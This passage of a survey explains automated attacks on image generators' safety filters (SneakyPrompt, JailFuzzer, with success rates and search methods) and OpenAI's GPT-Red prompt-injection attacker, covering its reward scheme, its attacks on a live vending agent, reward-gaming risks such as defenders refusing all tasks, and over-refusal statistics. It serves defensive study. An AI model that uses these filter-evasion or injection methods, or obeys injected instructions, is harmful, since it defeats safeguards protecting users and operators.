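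Huang and colleagues also tried an even smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, as a single rewriter. Before training, it raised the aesthetic score from 5.37 to 5.62, but ImageReward fell from 1.06 to 0.60 and the pictures matched the users' words less well. Another untrained rewriter, given a dictionary-style description of a bus, produced a prompt for "a large, modern sedan". After the 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on three scorers together, its aesthetic score was lower (5.48) but its ImageReward was much better (1.19), so anyone choosing by aesthetic score alone would have picked the worse version.

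### Hidden rewriting

With a built-in rewriter, people don't have to learn which phrases an image model responds to. Rewriting can also make the images somewhat more varied. Wang and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev produces almost the same image every time it gets the same prompt, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.93. Rewriting the prompt differently each time lowered the similarity to about 0.85. Services can also use rewriting as a safety measure.

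The user, however, may not know that the prompt is being rewritten. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, tested the effect in a December 2023 experiment with 1,893 people. Each person had at least ten tries at reproducing a target picture, with a bonus for the best results. The researchers randomly assigned them DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with its default rewriting, in which GPT-4 silently changed every prompt. They measured CLIP similarity to the target, and a second measure, DreamSim, gave consistent results.

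People using DALL-E 3 without the default rewriting came closer to the target than those using DALL-E 2. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3, which produced 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people changing how they wrote prompts after seeing what the better model could do.

Hidden rewriting erased 58% of the improvement. On these figures, people who wrote prompts for DALL-E 3 with the rewriter on did slightly worse than if they had reused prompts written for the older model. The loss may be larger, because the researchers couldn't turn the rewriting off completely in the comparison group.

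Copying a picture is a hard test for a rewriter because it can't see the target and adds details that may contradict it. Someone who only wants a nice picture of a castle might welcome those details. Unlike the Prompt Enhancer, GPT-4 also wasn't trained on the pictures its rewrites produced. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that hidden rewriting can hinder a user with a definite picture in mind, but weak evidence of how much today's trained rewriters hinder such users.

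In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asked for a father and son asleep on a sofa in the same position, wearing matching plaid pyjamas. An untrained Qwen3-4B rewrote the prompt and left out the pyjamas and the matching position. It also added that the father was "Caucasian" and the son a young adult. A user who saw only the picture would probably blame the image model and might ask for the pyjamas more forcefully, but the rewriter could drop them again. The trained version kept the pyjamas and the position, though it also specified the son's age.

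If a service showed the rewritten prompt and let the user edit it, the user could easily find and undo such changes. *PromptCharm* (2024), a tool for writing image prompts, takes this approach because earlier studies had found that people doing creative work want some control instead of full automation. A service can also rewrite less. VisualPrompter leaves the user's description unchanged when the first picture has everything the user asked for. For image editing, the Agentic Prompt Enhancer's router can pass on a clear instruction without rewriting it.

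## Automated search against image generators' safety filters

The hidden prompt rewriting in DALL-E 3 was partly a safety measure, one of several that image services use. To find prompts that get past these safeguards, an attacker can use much the same search loop that PRISM uses to describe a photo. The attack then targets a whole system, in which the image model is usually separate from the filters that determine whether the user sees the picture.

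### Where the safeguards sit

- On the prompt. The service can check the text against a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a language model with a written policy, and refuse or rewrite it.
- Inside the model. Developers can leave unwanted pictures out of the training data, adjust the weights afterwards so that the model no longer draws a certain concept, or steer it away from that concept while it draws.
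- On the finished picture. A classifier inspects the picture before the user sees it. Stable Diffusion's open-source filter compares the picture's CLIP embedding with those of 17 unsafe concepts, and blocks it if any match is too close.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes safeguards at all three points. Testers of early versions got past the prompt checks, and OpenAI concluded that it needed several layers of protection.

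### A search with two scores

When PAIR attacks a chat model, a judge reads the answer and decides whether it is a jailbreak. With an image generator, a prompt can pass every filter and still produce a picture of something else. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, therefore set two conditions for success:

s = 1 if the filters allow the request and sim(x, u) ≥ δ, otherwise s = 0

Here u is the original prompt that the filter blocked, x is the picture from the new prompt, sim is their CLIP similarity, and δ is a threshold. If a filter bans cats and the original prompt asks for a cat on a windowsill, a picture of an empty windowsill would pass the filter but fail the second condition.

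The two conditions conflict because the filter is designed to block the content that the second one requires. The closer a candidate prompt is in meaning to the original, the more likely it is to produce that content, but also the more likely it is to be blocked. The search can succeed only where the filter and the image model interpret a prompt or a picture differently.

*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024) measured the conflict by varying δ in an attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its built-in filter.

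| Required similarity (δ) | Prompts for which the search succeeded (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 100 | 4.1 |
| 0.26 | 100 | 7.0 |
| 0.28 | 95.4 | 11.8 |
| 0.30 | 90.8 | 23.2 |

A success rate for this kind of attack therefore means little without the threshold behind it.

### Two attacks from 2023 and 2024

Yang and colleagues describe SneakyPrompt as the first automated attack on image generators' safety filters. During the attack, a small model trained by reinforcement learning changes part of the blocked prompt and sends the result to the generator. Its reward depends on whether the new prompt passes the filter and how closely the image matches the original prompt. The attack needs only black-box access to the generator.

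Yang and colleagues tested their automated search on DALL-E 2 with OpenAI's filters, and on Stable Diffusion with several open-source ones. It found prompts that made DALL-E 2 produce prohibited pictures, which none of the earlier methods they tried could do. On Stable Diffusion, it used fewer queries than existing attacks on text classifiers and produced better pictures. According to the first version of their paper, an earlier manual method had passed Stable Diffusion's filter only 23.51% of the time. They reported their findings to OpenAI and to Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. Stability AI offered to work with them on stronger filters, and OpenAI did not reply.

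Dong and colleagues' JailFuzzer replaces the small learning model with language models, much as PAIR did for jailbreaks. A vision-language model proposes new prompts and checks the pictures. A second model predicts which candidate is most likely to work, so the system sends fewer prompts to the generator. Both models can use earlier successes, including those for other requests. Without this memory, the success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 100% to 82%.

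Dong and colleagues started from 200 prompts for prohibited content and set δ at 0.26, as in SneakyPrompt. For DALL-E 3, they used half of the prompts. The last column shows how often a successful prompt worked again with new random noise.

| Target and filter | Success (%) | Average queries | Success on reuse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, banned words | 100 | 2.9 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, text classifier | 88.3 | 15.5 | 100 |
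| Stable Diffusion 1.4, image classifier | 100 | 6.9 | 54.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, built-in filter | 100 | 7.0 | 50.5 |
| DALL-E 3, OpenAI's filters | 81.9 | 15.3 | 67.7 |

A prompt that passes a text filter once will pass it again, because the filter always gives the same result for the same text. An image filter checks a newly generated picture each time, and it blocked about half of the attempts to reuse a successful prompt. The text classifier was the hardest filter to pass in a first search, but Dong and colleagues call it conservative, so it may also block many harmless prompts.

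SneakyPrompt's prompts were improbable text, like GCG's suffixes, with average perplexities of roughly 340 to 1,150. JailFuzzer's were between 28 and 39, and a perplexity filter stopped none of them. Filters for strange wording therefore miss fluent prompts here, as they did with PAIR.

Both studies also used a filter that blocks cats and dogs as a harmless stand-in, to show results without prohibited pictures. JailFuzzer got past that filter 94 to 97% of the time.

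### What a success rate counts

JailFuzzer's 81.9% on DALL-E 3 probably overstates how many harmful pictures it produced. A CLIP similarity of 0.26 indicates that a picture roughly matches the original prompt, but not that it contains the prohibited part. Dong and colleagues also report FID, which measures how different two collections of pictures are. Compared with real prohibited pictures, unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures made from the original prompts scored 133, unrelated pictures 299, and the DALL-E 3 pictures 309. By this measure, the DALL-E 3 pictures were no closer to prohibited content than unrelated pictures. Dong and colleagues attribute the high score to DALL-E 3's distinctive style, and the small number of pictures may also have raised it.

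OpenAI ran into the same gap between prompts and pictures when it built DALL-E 3's image classifier. It first labelled training pictures by whether a text filter had flagged their prompts, but flagged prompts often gave safe pictures, and the wrong labels made the classifier worse. After OpenAI cleaned the data, the classifier caught 94% of the sexual pictures from an early user trial and 78% of a deliberately hard set of 64. On another test, it flagged 10.4% of harmless pictures. A study that uses such a classifier to judge its results will also miss some sexual pictures and flag some harmless ones.

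Filters also block harmless prompts. DALL-E 2's filter blocked some of PEZ's and PRISM's descriptions of everyday objects. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this systematically with 1,800 harmless prompts that sound risky, such as one for a fireworks tutorial set in the game Minecraft, paired with 1,785 harmful ones. A safe response to a harmful prompt is either a refusal or a harmless picture.

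| System | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Safe responses to harmful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 | 19.5 |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9 | 62.2 |
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT website | 51.7 | 82.5 |

Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse. The two versions of DALL-E 3 suggest that stricter settings increase both safety and wrongful refusals, in this case by 15 and 33 points. But DALL-E 3's developer interface did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both measures, so a better filter can improve safety without refusing more harmless prompts. Some filters were inconsistent. On prompts about illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro and the ChatGPT website refused the harmless versions more often than the harmful ones.

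Even a small rate of wrongful refusals affects many people on a large service. Users of OpenAI's services make 4 billion pictures a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), so a filter that wrongly blocked one request in a hundred would block about 40 million a week.

### Generators of 2025 and 2026

Automated search still works on some newer open models. *JANUS* (2026) raised the best success rate, measured by ASR-8, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo from 25.30% to 43.15%.

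Developers provide the most detailed figures on commercial systems. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts written to produce prohibited images. An automatic grader decided which images broke the rules, using the consensus of ten judgments. OpenAI then checked which of those images its filters would have caught. In thinking mode, the model reasons before it generates an image.

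| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Share that broke the rules (%) | 22.0 | 6.7 |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check (%) | 77.2 | 47.8 |
| Of these, caught by the image check (%) | 87.3 | 76.9 |
| Of these, caught by either (%) | 96.1 | 87.5 |
| Share of all pictures that broke the rules and escaped both (%) | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Even prompts written to cause harm produced a prohibited picture only 22% of the time in standard mode, so assuming that every prompt that passes a filter produces a harmful picture would greatly inflate a success rate. Thinking mode produced fewer prohibited pictures because OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. But the filters caught a smaller share of the prohibited pictures it did produce, so the final result was almost the same in both modes.

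The figures also support using both checks. If the checks made their mistakes independently, 2.9% of the prohibited pictures would get past both in standard mode and 12.0% in thinking mode. The actual rates were 3.9% and 12.5%, so each check caught much of what the other missed.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gave rates of 1.09% and 1.41% for the two versions of Images 2.5. Images 2.0 scored 1.64% on the same test, nearly twice its April figure, which shows how much these numbers depend on the test. For Images 2.6, released in November, OpenAI used 3,077 prompts and found rates of 1.72% and 2.14%, not significantly different from those for 2.5, according to Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026).

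These tests used fixed sets of prompts. An attacker who can learn from each blocked attempt would probably do better, as adaptive attacks did against defences for language models. Simply repeating attempts would also help, as it does against chat models. But a long search leaves a record of blocked requests. OpenAI looks for patterns of biological misuse across conversations and suspends some accounts, and similar monitoring could interrupt a search for prompts that produce other prohibited content.

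There is less evidence on other companies' generators. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro complied with rules based on regulations in 65.59% of cases and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 in 57.53%. These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because the rules and prompts are different.

### Rewriting the prompt

With DALL-E 3, ChatGPT rewrote prompts partly to remove public figures' names and to describe branded objects generically. It changed a request for LeBron James as a jockey to one for "a professional basketball player", so the user still got a picture, whereas a filter would have blocked the request.

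OpenAI tested the full set of safeguards on 500 synthetic requests for public figures. An early version had produced them in 2.5% of its pictures, and the launch version produced none. On 500 harder prompts from the user trial, 0.7% still produced a public figure, while ChatGPT refused 33.8% and the image system blocked 29.0%. OpenAI had added refusals, a longer list of banned names and an image classifier along with the rewriting, so these results don't show how much the rewriting contributed.

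JailFuzzer's result on DALL-E 3 doesn't show how prompt rewriting affects attacks either, because Dong and colleagues prevented the rewriting during that test. In another test, JailFuzzer succeeded 81% of the time against POSI, a separate defence that rewrites prompts.

Rewriting can change legitimate users' prompts in ways they didn't ask for. OpenAI's card includes a prompt about tiny potato kings, to which the rewriter added a Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens. Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting as a way to reduce wrongful refusals. For harmless prompts that touched on illegal activities, refusals on the ChatGPT website fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

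Microsoft's Azure service rewrites every DALL-E 3 prompt by default and returns the new prompt with the image, so developers can see what changed.

### Removing concepts from the model

Anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safety filter. Concept removal changes the model's weights, so the protection comes with the model. A prompt for the removed concept usually produces a harmless picture instead of a refusal.

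Dong and colleagues tested JailFuzzer against two concept-removal methods, and it succeeded 94% of the time against UCE and 82% against SafeGen. These figures are better evidence of harm than the main results, because the search continued until an automatic detector found prohibited content in the image. They suggest that the methods weaken the link between ordinary wording and a concept without fully removing the model's ability to draw it. Cheng and colleagues write that concept removal tends to fix only isolated problems, since fine-tuning is expensive and training data is limited.

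Removal also applies no matter who is asking, so a model that can't draw nudity is no use for illustrating a medical textbook that needs it. Removing material before training can have wider side effects. OpenAI's broad filters for sexual pictures removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which biased the model against generating women. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened those filters and added narrower ones for the most explicit material.

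### Checking the finished picture

In the Images 2.0 test, the image check was the stronger single layer in both modes. It evaluates the generated image, regardless of how the prompt was worded. Image checks work less well when the harm isn't visible. FLUX1.1 Pro, which relies on an image checker, refused 97% of harmful prompts about violence but only 10% of those about individuals' privacy.

The service can check a picture only after generating it, so every block wastes computation and the user's time. A wrongly blocked user may get only a black image. DALL-E 3 reduced this problem for innocent prompts that happened to produce sexual pictures. When the classifier flagged a picture, the system generated another while steering away from whatever had triggered the flag. This reduced the share of such pictures to 0.7% on a set of prompts chosen to cause them.

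Images 2.6 can produce animated GIFs, in which the motion or the order of the frames can break a rule even if every frame is acceptable. Arab48 reports that OpenAI still finds such violations difficult to detect and has made some of its rules stricter for GIFs than for still pictures, so it refuses some animations whose individual frames it would allow.

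## GPT-Red: an attacker trained to make its targets more robust

PAIR's attacker learns from its failures within a single search, but its weights never change, so it doesn't improve from one search to the next. A developer can instead train an attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks, much as Hao and colleagues trained Promptist to write image prompts. The developer can then train the target models on the attacks it finds. OpenAI did this on a very large scale with GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026.

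### Earlier trained attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) trained one language model to attack another, using a classifier of toxic text to score the target's answers. An attacker trained this way tends to find one attack that works and then repeat it with small changes. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) reran the method against GPT-4 Turbo and measured how varied the jailbreaks were, where 0 would mean they were all practically the same.

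| Attacker | Success (%) | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 1 | 0.24 |
| Perez and colleagues' method | 96 | 0.02 |
| Reward for reaching many different goals | 89 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus a reward for new tactics | 79 | 0.14 |

Near-copies of one attack expose only one weakness, so they make poor training data even if almost all of them work. Beutel and colleagues therefore had a language model write thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. The attacker made several attempts at each goal. From the second attempt on, its reward was:

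reward = success × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The terms are multiplied, so an attack that fails on one can't make up for it with the others. Ignoring length, a near-copy with a success score of 0.9 and a difference score of 0.1 gets 0.09, while a less reliable but more original attack that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36.

But the jailbreaks rarely reached their assigned goals. The versions with a reward for new attacks did so only 3% of the time. In another case of overoptimisation, the attacker had mostly learned to trigger a general moderation classifier, which supplied half of its success score. For prompt injection, the assigned goal was the only measure of success, and the full method reached it 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker.

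A year later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attacker trained to target the agent in the Atlas browser, which reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. The attacker could try a draft attack in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before submitting it. OpenAI hides that reasoning from outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over theirs.

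Some of the attacks led the agent through harmful tasks lasting dozens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that neither OpenAI's human red-teamers nor outside reports had described. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI still thinks that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

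GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. A model can safely refuse a jailbreak because the requested content is itself unwanted, but an injection may ask for something ordinary. For example, a model should send a file to an outside address if the user requested it, but not if the instruction came from a web page. A filter for harmful content may not distinguish between these cases, so the model has to track where each instruction came from.

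OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages rank highest, followed by the developer, the user and the results of tools such as web search. A direct injection conflicts with an instruction from a higher level, such as a developer's instruction never to reveal a PIN. An indirect injection comes from tool results, the lowest level. In both cases, the model should usually ignore the injected instruction and continue its task.

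### Training attacker and defenders together

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call the models under attack defenders. They took ordinary tasks from OpenAI's model training, such as searching the web, reading email or editing code, and gave the attacker control of one small part of each. A training round for indirect injection goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place for the attack. The place is a single tool result or a few minor files, since a real attacker may control one web page but not the search engine.
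2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises the draft. It can repeat this until its budget runs out.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. If this breaks the rules of the exercise, it earns nothing.
4. The system inserts the attack into the defender's task, and the defender continues from there.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to their rewards.

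In simplified form, the rewards are:

| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the injected instruction | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores it and completes the task | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores it but doesn't complete the task | 0 | 0 |

The last row is why the defender must finish its task. If it were rewarded just for resisting attacks, it could get a perfect score by refusing every task or never opening an email, which would make it very hard to attack but useless.

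Training both sides together also produces new attacks as the defender improves. Models quickly overfit to a fixed set of attacks, and people can't write new ones fast enough to prevent this. In joint training, the attacker's success rate dips whenever the defender learns to resist its current approach, and recovers when the attacker finds another. Wallace and colleagues compared this with training against attackers whose weights stayed fixed, using a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. The defender trained against a learning attacker became the most robust to direct injections it hadn't trained on.

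GPT-Red's attacks vary because it trains against many defenders, whereas the 2024 system used a special reward to encourage variety. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. It had to probe each defender when there were many with different weaknesses. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that beat one didn't always work on the other eight.

Revising drafts also seems to help more here than it did in PRISM, where most of the gain came from making many separate attempts. Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with successive revisions, giving an untrained attacker the same number of queries for each. Revising worked better, especially with a large number of queries. This may be because an attacker can learn more about what went wrong from a defender's reasoning and actions than from a similarity score.

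The attackers sometimes exploited ambiguous rules by finding requests for which the grading code marked a defender's reasonable answer as a failure. Some of the recorded attack successes are therefore grading errors.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's training as the largest published safety training run. It took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

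### Tests against people and working agents

To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection and had GPT-Red write new attacks to replace the contestants' attacks. Both sets of attacks targeted GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on any of the scenarios.

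Part of that gap comes from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack per scenario, and considerably better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red did better still with the same tool, so its training clearly helped too. However, the scenarios fixed in advance where the attack would go and what it had to achieve, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of situations or types of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't. The target was also fairly easy, since OpenAI began training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors only after GPT-5.1.

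A second test targeted Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It practised on a simulation and then achieved all three on the real agent.

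This shows that attacks found in simulation can work on a live system. But it was only one system, and the simulation closely matched it. An outside attacker could rarely build such a close match. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it announced the result.

In a third test, GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without attack training tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten new scenarios. Over three runs each, they did about equally well on the easy scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. The training seems to matter most in scenarios that are too hard for a capable general model.

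### How robust GPT-5.6 became

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used its attacks, alongside ordinary tasks, to train GPT-5.6. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injections, Sol fails one-sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. That ratio doesn't give the failure rate itself, since drops from 30% to 5% and from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold.

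Other tests gave much higher rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports indirect-injection figures that OpenAI added to the model's system card in August. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* gives a result for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, more than 90% of which had worked on GPT-5. The table compares these results with those from the held-out tests in Wallace and colleagues' paper.

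| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05 |
| OpenAI's indirect injection tests (Sol) | 3.77 |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | under 4 |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | under 23 |
| Strong attacks and whole types of task left out of training | 11 to 50 |
| Contestants' attacks from the 2025 competition | 0 |

Indirect injections worked about 75 times as often as direct ones. They are also the greater danger for an agent, because anyone who can send it an email can attempt one. If attempts were independent, 20 of them at a 3.77% success rate would have about a 54% chance of at least one success. TechRepublic points out that these rates are not the odds of a breach in practice. A real service also has safeguards outside the model, which Wallace and colleagues left out when they tested the competition scenarios.

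GPT-Red supplied most of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 had already trained against it. A model can learn to resist one attacker without becoming robust to others. HarmBench's training against GCG, for example, gave less protection from attacks written in ordinary prose. The 0.05% figure is therefore strong evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, but much weaker evidence that it resists other attackers.

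The fifth row of the table is the best evidence that the robustness carries over to attacks and tasks not used in training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded some collections of tasks, and everything involving coding agents, from training. Robustness in all of these held-out cases rose during training but remained far from complete.

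The 0% result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the contestants wrote their attacks for earlier models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. A better test would use a strong attacker that is unrelated to GPT-Red and could revise its attacks against GPT-5.6. Milad Nasr, one of GPT-Red's developers, earlier led the study that broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted in this way.

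Nor does resisting injections make a model resist jailbreaks. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the requests.

A model can also look more robust because it has become less capable or refuses more. OpenAI checked for both, using general capability tests and a set of legitimate requests meant to reveal excessive refusal. It found that ordinary abilities were unaffected and concluded that the model was resisting malicious instructions rather than avoiding tools or refusing legitimate work. This is consistent with how GPT-Red's defenders were rewarded. But OpenAI wrote the refusal tests itself, and users will make requests it didn't anticipate.

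### What GPT-Red misses

GPT-Red is weak at attacks that build up over a conversation and at those that use images. In some training exercises it talks to the defender over several turns, and in others it uses an image generator to put its instructions into a picture, such as a scanned document. But it has had less training on these attacks, and on jailbreaks, than on text injections in a single message.

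*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared human red-teamers, working over several turns, with a combination of automated attacks. The human red-teamers' success rates were 19 to 65% higher, depending on the defence. Those automated attacks were much weaker than GPT-Red, so the gap may be smaller now. The study still shows that a defence that looks strong against single messages can fail in a conversation.

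OpenAI still employs human red-teamers, who find attacks that GPT-Red misses. It also gives GPT-Red attacks that people invented and has it try every variation to find the most effective version. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results look very promising, but that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed.

Other companies also pay for human attacks. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan opened a contest in indirect prompt injection with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that such work now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. This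 decline makes automated attackers more valuable, but it also leaves fewer people to find the weaknesses those attackers miss.

### Why GPT-Red stays inside OpenAI

OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-Red to do harm, so it keeps the model separate from those it sells and out of attackers' hands. Customers still benefit, because GPT-Red made GPT-5.6 more robust. OpenAI is also confident that nobody could easily build an equally strong copy, because its researchers had worked on GPT-Red for more than a year with far more computing power than most attackers could afford.

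Keeping GPT-Red secret doesn't stop other people from finding similar attacks. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct injections that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. An unaffiliated team found a very similar attack at around the same time, during a contest OpenAI organised. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found it first, but for other developers' models the order matters less than the fact that outsiders could find it without GPT-Red.

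### Newer models and other laboratories

*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German consultancy ctsd, reports that OpenAI's newer model Astra stopped 99.99% of direct injections but failed in 8.5% of indirect tests, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that indirect injection remains harder to stop than direct injection. They don't show that Astra is worse than Sol, at 3.77%, because the rates depend heavily on which attacks a test uses.

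Astra refused 91.5% of the cyberattack jailbreaks, up from Sol's 59%. But the system card for GPT-6.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI then adjusted what the models refuse.

OpenAI has since used automated red-teaming on another problem, in which outsiders try to extract a model's hidden reasoning so they can train their own models on it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. Both the model and its safeguards changed, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop was due to training.

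Training attacker and defender together predates GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues list *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) among the most similar earlier work, and say that their own contribution is mainly scale and variety. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that this kind of self-play protected models much better than training on fixed collections of attacks. These results from outside OpenAI make it more likely that GPT-Red's gains come from the method itself and not just from OpenAI's computing budget.

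Anthropic tests its models with an adaptive automated attacker called Shade. Superalign gives results for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released before GPT-5.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attacks succeeded, even with 200 attempts. An agent's exposure therefore depends greatly on what it can read and do, as well as on the model.

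People were less successful against the same model in a public challenge that Willison describes. They made 6,000 attempts to get an email agent running on Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret, and all of them failed. He takes this as a sign that the laboratories' training has made injection much harder, but still advises against relying on that training wherever a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

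## What the systems share and where they differ

These systems, from AutoPrompt to GPT-Red, all propose prompts, score the target model's outputs, and use the scores to decide what to try next. The table compares ten of them in order of publication.

| System | Proposer | Target model | Scorer | Access | How the search updates | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | Gradient shortlist for one position | BERT, RoBERTa | Probability of the right answer | White-box | Swaps one token | No |
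| Automatic Prompt Engineer | Language model | InstructGPT | Accuracy on examples | Black-box | Drops weak candidates | Yes |
| Promptist | Trained GPT-2 | Stable Diffusion | Aesthetic score and CLIP similarity | Black-box | Changes the proposer's weights | Yes |
| PEZ | Gradient on continuous vectors | Stable Diffusion, through CLIP | CLIP similarity | White-box | Moves the vectors, then picks the nearest tokens | Barely |
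| GCG | Gradient shortlists for every position | Open chat models | Probability of an agreeing opening | White-box | Keeps the best swap tested | No |
| PAIR | Language model | Chat models | Judge: jailbreak or not | Black-box | Adds each failure to the conversation | Yes |
| PRISM | Vision-language model | Image models | Judge: similarity from 0 to 10 | Black-box | Adds each picture and score to the conversation | Yes |
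| JailFuzzer | Vision-language model | Image services with filters | Passing the filter, and CLIP similarity | Black-box | Remembers earlier successes | Yes |
| GEPA | Language model that reads whole runs | Pipelines of model calls | Task score and written feedback | Black-box | Edits a pool of candidates | Yes |
| GPT-Red | Trained language model | OpenAI's models working as agents | Whether the target follows the injected instruction | Black-box, with the target's actions visible | Changes the attacker's and defenders' weights | Generally |

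It is hard to tell how a system works from its purpose. GCG and PAIR are both attacks, but GCG most resembles AutoPrompt and PAIR most resembles PRISM, neither of which is an attack. The readability of the prompts depends mainly on what generates them, since gradient methods produce near-gibberish and language models write prose, whether the purpose is image generation or jailbreaking.

### The same problem with a different scorer

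Chao and colleagues define PAIR's problem as follows, in the notation of the general formula:

find y such that J(y, x) = 1, where x ~ G(y)

He and colleagues define PRISM's as:

y* = argmax over y of Σᵢ E[ D(x, xᵢ) ], where x ~ G(y)

As before, y is the prompt and x is what the target model G returns, which is an answer in PAIR and a picture in PRISM. PAIR's judge J returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else, while PRISM's judge D scores how similar a picture is to the reference picture xᵢ. PAIR's loop can write image prompts as PRISM does if someone replaces the target model and the judge and rewrites the proposer's instructions to match.

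This is possible because the steps of the search don't depend on what the score measures. In the example of the party with no cake, the system kept the second prompt because it had the highest average. It would have kept the same prompt if the same scores had measured compliance with a forbidden request. Gradient methods are just as general, since a computer can calculate a gradient for any smooth loss. GEPA reverses the score, and that alone turns its optimiser into a search for instructions that make a model fail.

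Besides a numerical score, PAIR and PRISM show the language model that proposes prompts the earlier prompts and the target model's outputs, and they give it instructions that explain the goal. The steps of the loop stay the same across tasks, but these instructions have to change.

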